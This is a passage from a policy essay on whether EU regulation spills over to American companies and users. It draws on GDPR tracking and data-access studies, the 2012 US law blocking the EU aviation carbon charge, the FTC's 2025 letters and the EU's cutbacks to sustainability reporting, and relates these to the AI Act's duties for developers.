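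About 62% of the sites appeared to fall outside the GDPR because both their owners and their audiences were outside the EU. These sites also cut their contacts with outside companies when the law took effect. The total number of contacts soon returned to its earlier upward trend, faster than on European sites. Contacts that set cookies matter more for privacy, and their decline lasted longer.

The averages help to show the scale. Sites outside the law contacted 15.3 outside domains per page before the GDPR and 15.7 after it, because the general rise outweighed the sudden drop. The number of those domains that set cookies fell from 6.54 to 6.42, or just under 2%. On sites with a European owner and a European audience it fell by about 6%. (These simple averages understate the break in May 2018, since the use of outside services had been growing. The researchers' statistical model allows for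 that growth.)

So the GDPR probably did reduce tracking of some people it did not protect, but not by much. The law affected so much of the internet that the researchers had no clearly unaffected sites for comparison, which they said made strong causal claims difficult. They considered other explanations, such as privacy scandals and new tools that block trackers, but thought these unlikely to explain a change that coincided so closely with the GDPR.

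Some of the sites may in fact have been subject to the GDPR. The researchers identified a European audience from a site's web address, its language or its traffic ranking in EU countries. An English-language American site with a modest number of European customers could fail all three tests and still have duties under the law. Peukert and colleagues noted that foreign companies faced considerable uncertainty about whether the law applied to them. Some site owners may therefore have complied in case it did, which could look like a voluntary choice in the data.

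The drop was larger on less popular sites, while in Frankenreiter's study the more popular sites were the ones that extended rights to everyone. Both can be true because the measures are different. A small site that wants to satisfy the GDPR can delete an advertising tool from its only version of a page, which removes it for American visitors too. Keeping the tool for them would take extra work, whereas the site can withhold a right to deletion from Americans just by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

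Many websites do set cookies differently for Europeans and for other visitors, though, according to research by Dabrowski and colleagues that Frankenreiter cited. Companies also build a separate European version when enough money is at stake. ITIF's *GDPR Freeloaders* (2018) reported that the Washington Post had begun selling Europeans a subscription without advertisements or outside tracking for $30 more than its basic annual subscription. ITIF, a think tank critical of the GDPR, wanted more companies to do the same so that Europeans would bear the cost of their own rules.

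### Canadians who asked for their data

The best evidence of a European law improving how companies treated foreigners comes from Canada. For *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021) recruited people in Canada and the EU to ask 35 airlines and social media companies for the personal data those companies held on them. Participants sent the requests around the time the GDPR took effect, and the researchers compared the replies with those from studies carried out in 2013. Companies had become better at answering Canadians, whom the GDPR did not formally protect.

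Canada made a good test because its federal privacy law had not changed, so a new Canadian duty could not explain the improvement. The researchers attributed it to the Brussels effect, especially to enforcement. Europeans already had the right to see their data under the EU's 1995 directive. The GDPR kept much of the substance of those rules, and its biggest change was to raise the risk of punishment for breaking them.

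This conclusion may be compatible with Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, who did not find that fear of sanctions drove spillovers, because the two studies compared different things. The larger fines threatened every company serving Europe from 2018 and could have led all of them to spend money on compliance. A comparison between companies would then show why some extended the resulting protections to users outside Europe and others did not, which might depend on cost or on having European colleagues. The AI Act's training summaries are also consistent with enforcement playing an important role, since most appeared only around the time the Commission gained the power to fine.

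Thirty-five companies in two industries cannot represent the whole economy, and much else changed between 2013 and 2018, including public interest in privacy. A larger problem is that the findings may not apply to Americans. Canadians already had a legal right to see their data, though companies had often failed to honour it, and European enforcement seems to have made firms build procedures that also let them obey Canadian law. Americans had no general federal right of this kind, so a company could refuse them without breaking any such rule.

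The Canadian result therefore supports a narrower version of the persistence claim. Foreign enforcement can strengthen a domestic duty that a government neglects, as long as the duty is still law. It may do much less for people whose own government imposes no such duty.

### Which parts of the GDPR crossed the Atlantic

Companies mostly kept the GDPR's individual rights within Europe because those rights are easy to grant by location. Someone who wants their data deleted has to contact the company, which can ask where they live and reply accordingly. Refusing costs almost nothing and lets the company keep the data. Procedures are harder to limit by location. Once a company has trained a team and bought software to find one person's records, it can answer a Canadian's request at little extra cost. Website design falls in between, since running two versions takes effort but many companies do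 it.

| What the GDPR changed | How hard it was to confine to Europe | What people elsewhere received |
|---|---|---|
| Rights written in privacy policies | Easy, with one clause or a separate policy | Little from most US sites, more from the largest companies |
| Outside trackers on web pages | Possible, but requires a second version | A small reduction, with cookies falling more lastingly |
| Teams and software for answering requests | Harder, though a company can still refuse | Better answers for Canadians, who had a legal right to them |

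Economists and lawyers tend to explain the pattern by cost, but these results suggest that cost is only part of the explanation. Amazon separated its users and Google did not, though Google could have and both ran the same kind of worldwide business, so a theory based on the technology alone would wrongly predict what one of them did.

The GDPR is in one respect a harder case for the persistence claim than the AI Act, because most GDPR duties concern how companies treat individuals, whom they can sort by country. Several of the AI Act's main duties concern the model itself. Frankenreiter's results are therefore a good guide to what will happen to safeguards that a developer can switch on for Europeans alone, but not to whether Americans will use a tested model.

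Most of these measurements also cover a short period around May 2018, when companies had new systems, anxious lawyers and a great deal of press attention. Airbnb changed its wording within a year. If other companies did the same as the attention faded, the early studies would overstate the protection Americans have today, although the growth of state privacy laws since then could have had the opposite effect.

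### What compliance was worth in California

The rebuilding claim also requires that work done for the GDPR made an American law cheaper to obey. California is the obvious test. By spring 2018, campaigners there had collected 625,000 signatures for a privacy proposal inspired by the GDPR, nearly double the number they needed to put it to voters, according to AdExchanger's *The GDPR Effect Will Reverberate Way Beyond Europe*. State legislators passed their own privacy law that June, and it took effect in January 2020.

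California's 2019 official impact assessment estimated the initial cost of complying with the state's privacy law at up to $55 billion. Savings from earlier GDPR work could therefore be valuable, but how much a particular company saves depends on how much of the work overlaps, and so on whether it had applied the GDPR to its American customers.

An American online shop might have customers in both Europe and California. California's law lets people find out what data a company has on them, have it deleted, and stop the company from selling it. The GDPR has similar rules on access and deletion, but covers the sale of data through its general requirements on consent and other legal grounds. The shop would have to do four jobs. The costs in this example are invented and are in thousands of dollars.

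| Job | No GDPR work | GDPR for Europeans only | GDPR for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and catalogue Americans' data | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Set up a system for access and deletion requests | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Let customers refuse the sale of their data | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Write California notices and train staff | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 250 |

A shop that had given everyone GDPR rights would save 75% of the set-up cost of complying with a later American privacy law. One that had given them only to Europeans would save 35%, because it would already have suitable software and know how to catalogue data, but would still have to go through its American records. Frankenreiter's study suggests that the second case was much more common. At least for privacy, then, the less a company does for Americans voluntarily, the less existing work it can reuse to comply with a later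 American law.

Set-up costs are also only part of a company's potential losses. Suppose the shop loses $500,000 a year in revenue because customers refuse the sale of their data. Over three years, the law would then cost a shop with no GDPR experience $2.5 million. Earlier GDPR work for Europeans would reduce this by 14%, and worldwide GDPR work by 30%. For a company that makes most of its money from personal data, the reduction could be too small to affect whether it opposes the law.

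That may be why so many well-known companies fought the California proposal in 2018, as AdExchanger reported, while they were finishing their preparations for the GDPR. Their spending in Europe had not made them welcome a similar rule at home. The GDPR seems to have helped California's campaigners instead by giving them a model to adapt and drawing attention to data collection. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data, drew attention to it at the same time.

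### Eight years without a federal law

Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law, more than eight years after the GDPR took effect. This is the hardest fact to explain for anyone who expects legislation to follow once companies can comply cheaply. Large companies had already paid for GDPR systems, and some had applied the rights to Americans. Columbia Business School's *Hey US Tech Here Comes Brussels Effect* reports that Microsoft, Facebook and Apple supported a federal law. Their support fits Bradford's account of how companies come to want European-style rules at home well, but it has not led to a law.

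Members of Congress have disagreed about whether a federal privacy law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue, and compliance costs don't settle either question. A company can also support a federal law mainly because it would replace state laws, and so may oppose a bill that leaves them in place. The same disputes could arise over AI, no matter how much testing developers already do for the EU.

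Voluntary compliance may have reduced the pressure for a law. Davis told NYU Law that spillovers could provide a building block for federal legislation, or could somewhat weaken the push for it by making it seem less necessary. If Frankenreiter was right that some large companies extended GDPR rights to look responsible, they did so partly to make legislation seem less necessary. Four US senators had called on companies to adopt the GDPR's provisions voluntarily, according to *The GDPR*, a critical review published by the Federalist Society. A company that did so could tell Congress that it had already done what those senators wanted.

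This single federal failure shows that lower costs alone were not enough. It does not show which effect was stronger, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the GDPR. California's law shows that legislators may act while companies are still complaining about the expense.

Other countries have copied European privacy law, often so that their companies can receive Europeans' data freely, a motive that has little to do with firms' costs. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, so a government that wants unrestricted transfers has to satisfy the Commission. Mahieu and colleagues cited research that found this was a key concern when Canada drafted the privacy law it passed in 2000.

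Switzerland brought its law into line with the GDPR in September 2023. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) used 120 policies in four languages, labelled for seven aspects of compliance, to check a method for analysing tens of thousands of website policies from shortly before and after the change. It noted that countries often copy EU provisions, but that there is little empirical evidence of the effects. Even in privacy, the field with the most research on the Brussels effect, researchers know more about how companies rewrite their policies than about what a copied law adds.

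The United States avoided much of the pressure to copy the GDPR by negotiating special arrangements with the EU for data transfers. The AI Act creates even less pressure to copy it, because a developer's access to the European market does not depend on its home country's laws. OpenAI can sell a compliant model in Europe whether or not Congress regulates AI, so the EU has no comparable way to make American companies ask for a law at home.

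## When Washington forbids companies to obey foreign rules

A government can pass a blocking law, which forbids its companies to obey a foreign rule or lets an official forbid them to. It can also let companies obey the rule abroad but threaten to punish them for applying it to customers at home. In 2012 Congress passed a blocking law against a European carbon charge on airlines. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned technology companies that they might break American law by applying European and British online rules to Americans.

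Both methods threaten the persistence claim. A blocking law can make it illegal for a company to meet its foreign duty. A warning like the FTC's doesn't change that duty, but it discourages the company from extending the same treatment to Americans.

### The carbon charge

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) sets a falling limit on emissions from the industries it covers. Companies must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In 2008 the EU decided to include aviation. *Aviation and the European Union's Emission Trading Scheme* (Leggett, Elias and Shedd, 2012) explains that from January 1, 2012, the system covered most commercial flights to, from and within the EU, wherever the airline came from. Airlines needed allowances for the whole journey, so a flight from San Francisco to Frankfurt required them for the fuel burned over the United States and the Atlantic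 as well as over Germany.

A group of American airlines challenged the charge and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2011) ruled on December 21 that a plane at a European airport is on European territory and therefore subject to European law. Airlines that only crossed European airspace didn't need allowances. Those that chose to run commercial routes to or from European airports did, and the EU could make its environmental criteria a condition of that business. The court also allowed the EU to count emissions from the whole flight.

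The House of Representatives voted in October 2011 to bar American airlines from taking part in the EU's emissions trading scheme. The version that became law, the *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012), directs the Secretary of Transportation to bar them only if a ban would be in the public interest. The Secretary must consider the effects on consumers and airlines, on economic, energy and environmental security, and on foreign relations, and must hold a public hearing at least 30 days before imposing a ban.

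The Act also requires officials to hold airlines "harmless" from the scheme, but forbids using money appropriated by Congress to pay European taxes or penalties. An airline that obeyed an American ban could therefore have had to pay European penalties itself.

The European Commission suspended the charge for long-haul flights before the bill became law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 21, 2012 | The Senate passes the bill |
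| November 9, 2012 | The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, agrees on steps towards a global scheme |
| November 12, 2012 | The Commission announces that it will suspend the charge on flights into and out of Europe |
| November 13, 2012 | The House passes the bill |
| November 20, 2012 | The Commission formally proposes the suspension |
| November 27, 2012 | President Obama signs the bill |
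| April 2013 | Airlines' first deadline for handing over allowances |

### How much the American law mattered

The Commission announced the suspension 15 days before Obama signed the law, so the signing cannot have caused it, although the think tank American Action Forum's *U.S.-EU Aviation Carbon-price Battle Ahead?* (2026) presents the suspension as a result of the law. The prospect of a ban may still have influenced the Commission. The Senate had passed the bill and the House had passed a similar one a year earlier, so officials in Brussels could expect a law before the first deadline. The law firm HFW's *EU ETS update* (2013) noted that pressure on the EU intensified as that deadline approached.

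Congress continued with the bill after the EU's suspension because the suspension was temporary. Senator John Thune, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the EU had not ruled out future efforts to tax foreign carriers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). The Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. House passes superfluous bill* (2012) argued that the suspension and the talks at ICAO had made the bill unnecessary.

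The Commission gave those talks as its reason. It called the suspension a "gesture of good faith" in *Stopping the clock of ETS and aviation emissions* (2012), and its *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) does not mention the American bill. If the Commission had given in to threats, it would have had good reason to leave them out, but ICAO's council had made real progress by agreeing to set up a high-level policy group and to cut the options for a global scheme from three to one.

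The charge had helped produce that progress, so the EU had gained something from it before exempting long-haul flights. Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, wrote in a memo carried by the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that dislike of the European scheme had made many countries willing to act in ICAO.

China had meanwhile put direct commercial pressure on Europe. In March 2012 the head of Airbus and eight other aviation executives wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Spain and Germany asking for a compromise. The Irish Times reported that China had suspended $12 billion of Airbus orders and that the company considered 2,000 jobs at risk. Four days after the Commission's announcement in November, Airbus's president, Fabrice Brégier, wrote to China's aviation chief that the company had been "very active" in supporting the Chinese position. The campaign group T&E,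 which relayed Reuters' account of Brégier's letter, said that China later confirmed part of a suspended order for 45 planes.

Brégier was writing to a customer he wanted back, so he had a reason to exaggerate Airbus's influence. But the threat affected a company in which several European governments had a large interest. A blog post published by LSE (2012) just before the suspension had predicted that such threats would not be credible because the Airbus orders were small beside the €292.1 billion of goods that the EU imported from China in 2011. That comparison shows why the EU could have withstood a trade dispute, but it is weaker evidence of whether the governments closest to Airbus wanted one.

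The American bill probably added to the pressure on the Commission, but India also objected, and China's suspended orders had already begun to do economic damage. The talks at ICAO gave the Commission a respectable way to retreat. Washington would find it harder to build a similar coalition against the AI Act's frontier duties, because most of the developers subject to them are American.

### A one-year pause that lasted 14 years

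In 2016 ICAO's members agreed on a global scheme called CORSIA, which the United States joined. Airlines buy credits from environmental projects to offset emissions above a baseline, now 85% of the 2019 level. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) puts the price of these credits at about $10–22 per tonne, against €66–93 for a European allowance, and estimates that CORSIA covers about 60% of emissions from international aviation. The dispute therefore left American airlines with a climate obligation, though a far cheaper one than the European scheme would have imposed.

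The European charge had no comparable effect on flights within the United States. Airlines can calculate emissions route by route, so paying the charge on a flight to Frankfurt gave them no reason to pay it on a flight from Chicago to Denver.

The EU's suspension, announced for one year, runs until December 31, 2026, according to GreenAir News. On July 17, 2026, the Commission proposed a partial return to the original plan. From 2029, the ETS would cover flights from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. A flight from Paris to Dubai would need allowances for its emissions, but one from Paris to New York would not, according to T&E's *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights*. The current scope would apply through 2027 and 2028, according to Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026). Private jets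 flying to and from the United States would lose their exemption, regardless of distance.

Officials told the Financial Times that the Commission had first planned to cover all departing flights. According to Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026), which relays that account, the Commission's transport, industry and trade departments objected, partly because they feared trade retaliation. The 5,000-kilometre limit was the compromise. T&E calculated that the limit leaves 47% of European aviation emissions without a carbon price and costs the EU about €4.2 billion in revenue.

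The concession did not satisfy the Department of Transportation, which said it was "deeply concerned" and would act as needed to protect American consumers and businesses. The Gulf states, whose airports the proposal does cover, objected more directly. At an ICAO meeting in November, Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, asked other countries to oppose overlapping emissions schemes, according to Reuters' *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency*. The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the proposal. If it passes, the Commission will assess CORSIA again in 2032 and may then seek to cover all departures, including those to the United States.

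The 2012 blocking law remains in force, and Congress has never amended it. American Action Forum thought the Secretary of Transportation would very likely use it if the EU extended the charge to transatlantic flights. Its estimate that the extension would cost American airlines at least €9 billion a year is much less certain, because it uses the share of routes that passengers might avoid by changing planes outside Europe as a proxy for the share of emissions. It also counts European airlines' flights to the United States along with American airlines' flights.

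No Secretary appears to have barred an airline from the scheme, but the Commission left American routes out of its proposal 14 years after the law passed. Fear of tariffs could explain the omission just as well, and the limit also excludes China's routes. But American airlines were excused before their first payment was due, even though the European court had confirmed the EU's right to charge these flights.

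### The FTC's letters

On August 21, 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to technology companies about foreign rules. The FTC named 14 recipients, including Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and X, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the letter, Ferguson criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act, but did not mention the AI Act.

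Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman, worried that companies might apply foreign rules to Americans even when those rules did not require it. He wrote in the letter that foreign governments might count on companies' incentive to simplify their work by "applying uniform policies across jurisdictions". He was describing the de facto Brussels effect, which he wanted to stop.

Ferguson's legal argument relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. A company might deceive Americans if it promised to encrypt their messages and then weakened the encryption to satisfy a foreign government, or if it removed their posts because of a foreign law without prominently disclosing it. He added that applying a foreign country's censorship rules to people outside that country might be unfair in itself.

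The argument about broken security promises is conventional, since the FTC has brought such cases for more than two decades. The censorship argument is much weaker. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, pointed out that an unfairness case requires a legally recognised harm that consumers cannot avoid. The First Amendment protects Americans from censorship by their own government, so it offers little help when a private platform removes a post. He thought a company could avoid such a case by treating Americans separately or by telling them prominently how foreign rules had affected its policies.

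In February 2025 Britain demanded access to encrypted data that people stored with Apple. The company withdrew its strongest cloud encryption only from British users instead of weakening it for everyone. In the week of Ferguson's letters, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The British government had not confirmed this when Zweifel-Keegan wrote. If Gabbard was right, direct talks between the two governments did more for Apple's users than a consumer protection case was likely to do.

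The letters invited each company to arrange a meeting by August 28 but did not open any cases, and it is unclear whether enforcement followed. Even without a case, a warning can change what companies do. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, a briefing by Ridgway, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advised companies to be cautious before adopting the same content moderation or data security practices worldwide.

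The letters raise X, the cost of extending a foreign rule to Americans. In the earlier example of an AI label that users ignore, the developer showed the label everywhere for $10,000 because limiting it to Europe would have cost $100,000. If its lawyers then saw a 5% chance of an FTC case costing $3 million, the expected cost of the worldwide label would rise to $160,000, and the developer would show it only in Europe. In the testing example, a separate American model cost $60 million and delaying the launch cost $5 million. A 5% chance of a $100 million case would double the expected cost of the single tested model to $10 million, still far below $60 million. (All these figures are invented.) Such threats are most effective against duties that a company can already limit to the foreign market at low cost.

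### A blocking law for AI testing

In March 2025 Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee introduced the PROTECT USA Act, which would forbid many American companies, including federal contractors, to comply with foreign sustainability due-diligence rules. The bill went further than the FTC's later warning. Its main target was the EU law that requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. Hagerty's bill would write the ban into the statute, whereas the 2012 airline law left the decision to the Secretary of Transportation. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse if it has not passed Congress by the end of the current term in early January 2027.

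A similar ban on complying with the AI Act would put American developers in the position that the airlines narrowly avoided. A developer that sold a model in Europe would have to break either European or American law, and could obey both only by leaving the European market. American companies that left would lose customers and give foreign competitors an opening. An administration that wants American AI to lead the world would have good reason to avoid such a ban. That may be why the more likely model is the 2012 law, under which an official can threaten to impose one.

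It would also be hard to write a ban on safety testing. Developers test models for their own purposes, and under the June 2026 order Washington invites them to submit their most capable models for testing before release. The government could hardly forbid tests it requests, so it would have to forbid only testing done for the EU. A developer could reply that it would have run the same tests anyway. Anthropic has already described much of its compliance framework as long-standing practice.

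Washington could more easily forbid developers to share the results. A law could bar them from giving the EU's AI Office unredacted safety frameworks, evaluation results or access to a model, and officials could defend it as protecting trade secrets or national security. The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed that an American order can delay European testing. Developers might still test the models Americans use, but the AI Office would be much less able to check their claims. Withholding the documents would probably also breach the AI Act, so developers might have to leave Europe after all.

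The FTC's theory fits testing badly. A test does not remove anyone's posts or expose anyone's data, and the AI Act requires companies to secure their models better. To show deception, the FTC would have to find a misleading statement to customers, and a developer could answer that it disclosed which foreign rules it follows in its published safety framework. To show unfairness, the FTC would have to prove a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh, and a few weeks' wait for a new model hardly meets that standard.

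The safeguards a developer adds after testing a model are easier to attack than the tests themselves. If a developer trains its model to refuse certain requests, a hostile official could call the refusals censorship on behalf of Brussels. That would be hard to argue about refusing to give instructions for a biological weapon. It would be easier to argue about harmful manipulation, one of the four dangers in the EU's Code of Practice, because limits on it can also affect political persuasion. The administration has already applied similar reasoning to American states. Trump's December 2025 order told the FTC to explain when the agency's ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

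A cautious developer might respond by applying its manipulation filters only in Europe, though it could not do the same with refusals trained into the model.

### No vote in Brussels

Cost and trade explain much of the American resistance, but there is also a democratic objection, since Americans cannot vote the EU's lawmakers in or out. Tom Petri, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, made this point in a 2012 statement, *Law Prohibits Unfair EU Taxation of U.S. Aviation*, saying that "the age of European imperialism is a thing of the past". The airline charge was easy to attack because it would have raised money for European governments from fuel burned far outside Europe. A safety test raises no revenue, but Americans still have no say in what it must cover.

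Supporters of the persistence claim cannot easily dismiss this, because they hope European rules will improve the products Americans use even though the government Americans elected has chosen not to require those improvements.

The Court of Justice answered the companies' version of the objection in 2011, reasoning that an airline accepts European rules when it chooses to fly to Europe. A developer likewise accepts them when it chooses to sell a model there. This is less convincing for American passengers or users, who made no such choice. Their objection still has a good answer when the company can confine a duty to Europe, because the company itself chose to treat Americans the same way. But when a duty shapes the model itself, as the copyright duty does, Europe in practice decides what Americans get.

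American law also reaches foreign companies. A European company that lists its shares in New York accepts American rules on corporate governance, and a European bank that deals with a country under American sanctions risks losing access to the dollar. In 1996, long before the AI Act, the EU passed its own blocking law against American sanctions concerning Cuba, Iran and Libya, and it updated the law in 2018 after Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. Many large European companies left Iran anyway rather than lose their American business.

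This history makes it hard for Washington to argue that Brussels is acting unusually. It does not make either practice democratic, since Europeans have no vote in Washington. It also suggests that companies caught between two laws tend to obey the government that can hurt them more. For American developers, whose headquarters, staff and most of their computing power are at home, that would usually be the United States. An American blocking law would therefore be harder to ignore than the European one was.

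European law affects Americans' AI models only as far as their elected representatives allow. Congress can pass stricter or weaker rules of its own to replace Europe's, or it can pass a blocking law. If the United States adopts its own rules on aircraft emissions, the 2012 Act even requires the Secretary of Transportation to reconsider any decision that a ban is in the public interest.

That reply addresses who has the final authority, but Americans still have little control over how European officials use theirs. If the AI Office accepts a weak safety report, an American user cannot read the confidential report or vote against anyone responsible for accepting it.

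## Sustainability reporting: when both sides retreat

The EU cut back its own sustainability rules between February 2025 and February 2026, so American companies escaped most of them without needing a blocking law. Meanwhile, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, was abandoning its own climate rule. The European and American rules gave way at about the same time, whereas the persistence claim assumes that the foreign rule outlasts the American one.

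### An American rule that never took effect

The SEC approved its climate disclosure rule on March 6, 2024. Three Democratic commissioners voted for it and two Republicans against, according to Associated Press' *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026). The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that almost every public company would have had to describe climate risks likely to have a material impact on its business. (In American securities law, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.) Larger companies would also have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, if material, and have an outside firm check them. The emissions requirement covered a company's own operations (Scope 1) and the energy it buys (Scope 2), but not its suppliers and customers (Scope 3).

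Opponents sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rule on April 4, 2024, less than a month after adopting it. On March 27, 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule in court. Its acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, called the rule "costly and unnecessarily intrusive" (SEC, 2025).

The appeals court would not remove the rule on the SEC's behalf. In September 2025 it put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through the normal procedure or defended it again. The SEC, which by then had three Republican members and no Democrats, proposed repeal in May 2026. So a formal rule takes much longer to remove than an executive order. But the slow procedure protected very little, because the SEC had taken only four weeks to suspend the rule and no company ever had to file anything under it.

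### What the EU had asked of American companies

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) entered into force in January 2023. Mondaq's *Simplification In Action* counts well over 1,000 data points in the directive's standards. Under its "double materiality" test, a company reports both how environmental and social problems affect its business and how its business affects people and the environment. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), which the PROTECT USA bill was written to block, goes beyond reporting by requiring companies to prevent and reduce the harm they find in their own operations and supply chains.

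Under the CSRD, the larger European subsidiaries of American groups had to report on themselves, and from 2029 an American parent with enough European sales would have to report on the whole group. A group report is public and covers a factory in Ohio as well as one in Germany, so a company cannot easily confine it to Europe. In that respect the CSRD promised Americans more than the AI Act does, because developers send their safety reports to the AI Office in confidence.

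When the SEC stopped defending its rule, advisers had good reason to warn companies that other laws still applied. In *SEC Votes to Drop Defense of Climate Reporting Rule* (2025), the International Sleep Products Association told the mattress industry that US companies would still have duties under California's climate laws and that four other states were considering similar laws. A company with large European sales could have added the CSRD to that list, but the European Commission had proposed cutting the directive a month before the SEC's vote, so California's laws were already the safer basis for such advice.

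### A year of cuts

The Commission made its proposal on February 26, 2025. In April, before settling the details, EU lawmakers postponed the CSRD by two years for large companies that had not yet begun reporting, and the CSDDD by one year. In November they let companies that were already reporting wait longer before estimating the financial effects of certain risks. The final law, Omnibus I, appeared on February 26, 2026.

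The EU's Omnibus I Directive raised the size thresholds steeply, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Pared Back ESG Rules In The Omnibus* (2026) and DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* explain. Crowell & Moring's *EU Sustainability Reporting Revamp* (2026) gives the old thresholds for the due diligence law, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Omnibus I Update* (2026) gives the new starting dates.

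| Law and type of company | Original threshold | Threshold after Omnibus I | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRD, EU company | Two of: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million in assets | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | 2027 financial year |
| CSRD, non-EU parent | Over €150 million turnover in the EU, plus a large or listed subsidiary there or a branch with over €40 million | At least €450 million turnover in the EU, plus a subsidiary or branch there with over €200 million | 2028 financial year |
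| CSDDD, EU company | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover | July 2029 |
| CSDDD, non-EU company | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU | July 2029 |

(The table leaves out special rules for franchises and for smaller listed companies.)

*Going After the Gatekeepers* (Governance & Accountability Institute, 2026) cites a calculation that the changes removed roughly 90% of companies from the CSRD. That figure covers companies of every nationality. The share of American parent companies removed may differ, because they face a separate test based on their European sales.

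An American manufacturer with €300 million in annual European sales and a large European subsidiary would have had to publish a group report under the original CSRD, but no longer has to. One with €1 billion in European sales must still report if it has a large enough subsidiary or branch there, but it is exempt from the due diligence law. One with €5 billion remains subject to both laws.

Lawmakers also reduced what the due diligence law requires of even the largest companies. They removed the duty to adopt a plan to align their business with climate goals. According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), they also dropped the EU-wide rules on when victims could sue and left that question to each member state.

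### European motives and American demands

The case for cutting the rules was strong in Europe before Trump had any influence over it. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, published two months before Trump's 2024 election, described the sustainability rules as a major source of regulatory burden. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* (2026) attributes the proposal to cut them to widespread concern about the cost to companies and to the EU's wish to become more competitive. European companies had the most to gain because they made up most of the companies covered and had to start reporting years before American parent companies.

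American businesses were also involved early. *By invitation only* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) summarises research by the campaign group Transparency International EU on a closed meeting that the Commission held on February 6, 2025, instead of a public consultation. The group obtained the list of participants 17 months later, and business interests accounted for at least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on it. Organisations linked to the US outnumbered those from most member states, but 15 of the 27 states had none there. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge, disclosed 12 meetings with interest groups before the proposal, a third of them with organisations based outside the EU or representing American business.

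Washington later obtained written promises from the EU, which are stronger evidence of influence than access alone. In a joint trade statement of August 21, 2025, the EU said it would try to keep both directives from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. It agreed to propose changes to the due diligence law's rules on civil liability and climate plans, and to work on American objections to applying that law to companies from countries with high-quality rules of their own.

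The final law delivered much of this, but the timing limits how much can be attributed to the statement. The Commission had already proposed dropping the EU-wide liability rules in February 2025, and national governments had backed the higher due diligence thresholds in June. American pressure may have mattered more for the climate plans, because the Commission originally proposed only weakening that duty and lawmakers later deleted it, though many European companies also wanted it gone. Most likely, European politics caused the cuts, and American demands made them harder to resist and perhaps somewhat deeper.

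The US kept up its pressure after the concessions. The US ambassador to the EU said in 2026 that the reforms had "failed to fully address U.S. concerns", and the objections included double materiality, according to the Governance & Accountability Institute. The US government had reacted similarly when the Commission left transatlantic flights out of its carbon proposal.

### Who kept reporting

If the persistence claim held for sustainability reporting, American companies with European reporting duties should have kept reporting after the SEC withdrew. Most large companies did, though fewer than before.

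Governance & Accountability Institute's *G&A Releases 15th Edition of Sustainability Reporting Trends* (2026) covers large American companies in the S&P 500 and the broader Russell 1000. The institute's *A Reporting Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the business research group The Conference Board showing that close to 300 companies in the still wider Russell 3000 published a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Most were small or medium-sized, but they included NextEra Energy, Charter Communications and Charles Schwab, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Färre företag publicerade hållbarhetsrapporter 2025*. *The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026*, by Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, separately tracked about 540 companies that had been in the S&P 500 at some point since 2020.

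| Companies | What was counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Share publishing sustainability information | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| Smaller half of the Russell 1000 | Share publishing sustainability information | 84.5% | 78.2% |
| Russell 3000 | Number of sustainability reports | About 1,740 | 1,444 |
| About 540 present or former S&P 500 companies | Share disclosing Scope 1 emissions | 83% | 74% |

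(The 2024 figure for the Russell 3000 follows from the reported fall of 17%.)

Delmas and colleagues found that the share of companies in their sample publishing reports fell by 6.8 percentage points, compared with the consultancy's 3.9 points for the S&P 500. The difference may come from their sample, which includes companies that have since left the index, or from a narrower definition of a report. Both studies show a clear fall from a high level.

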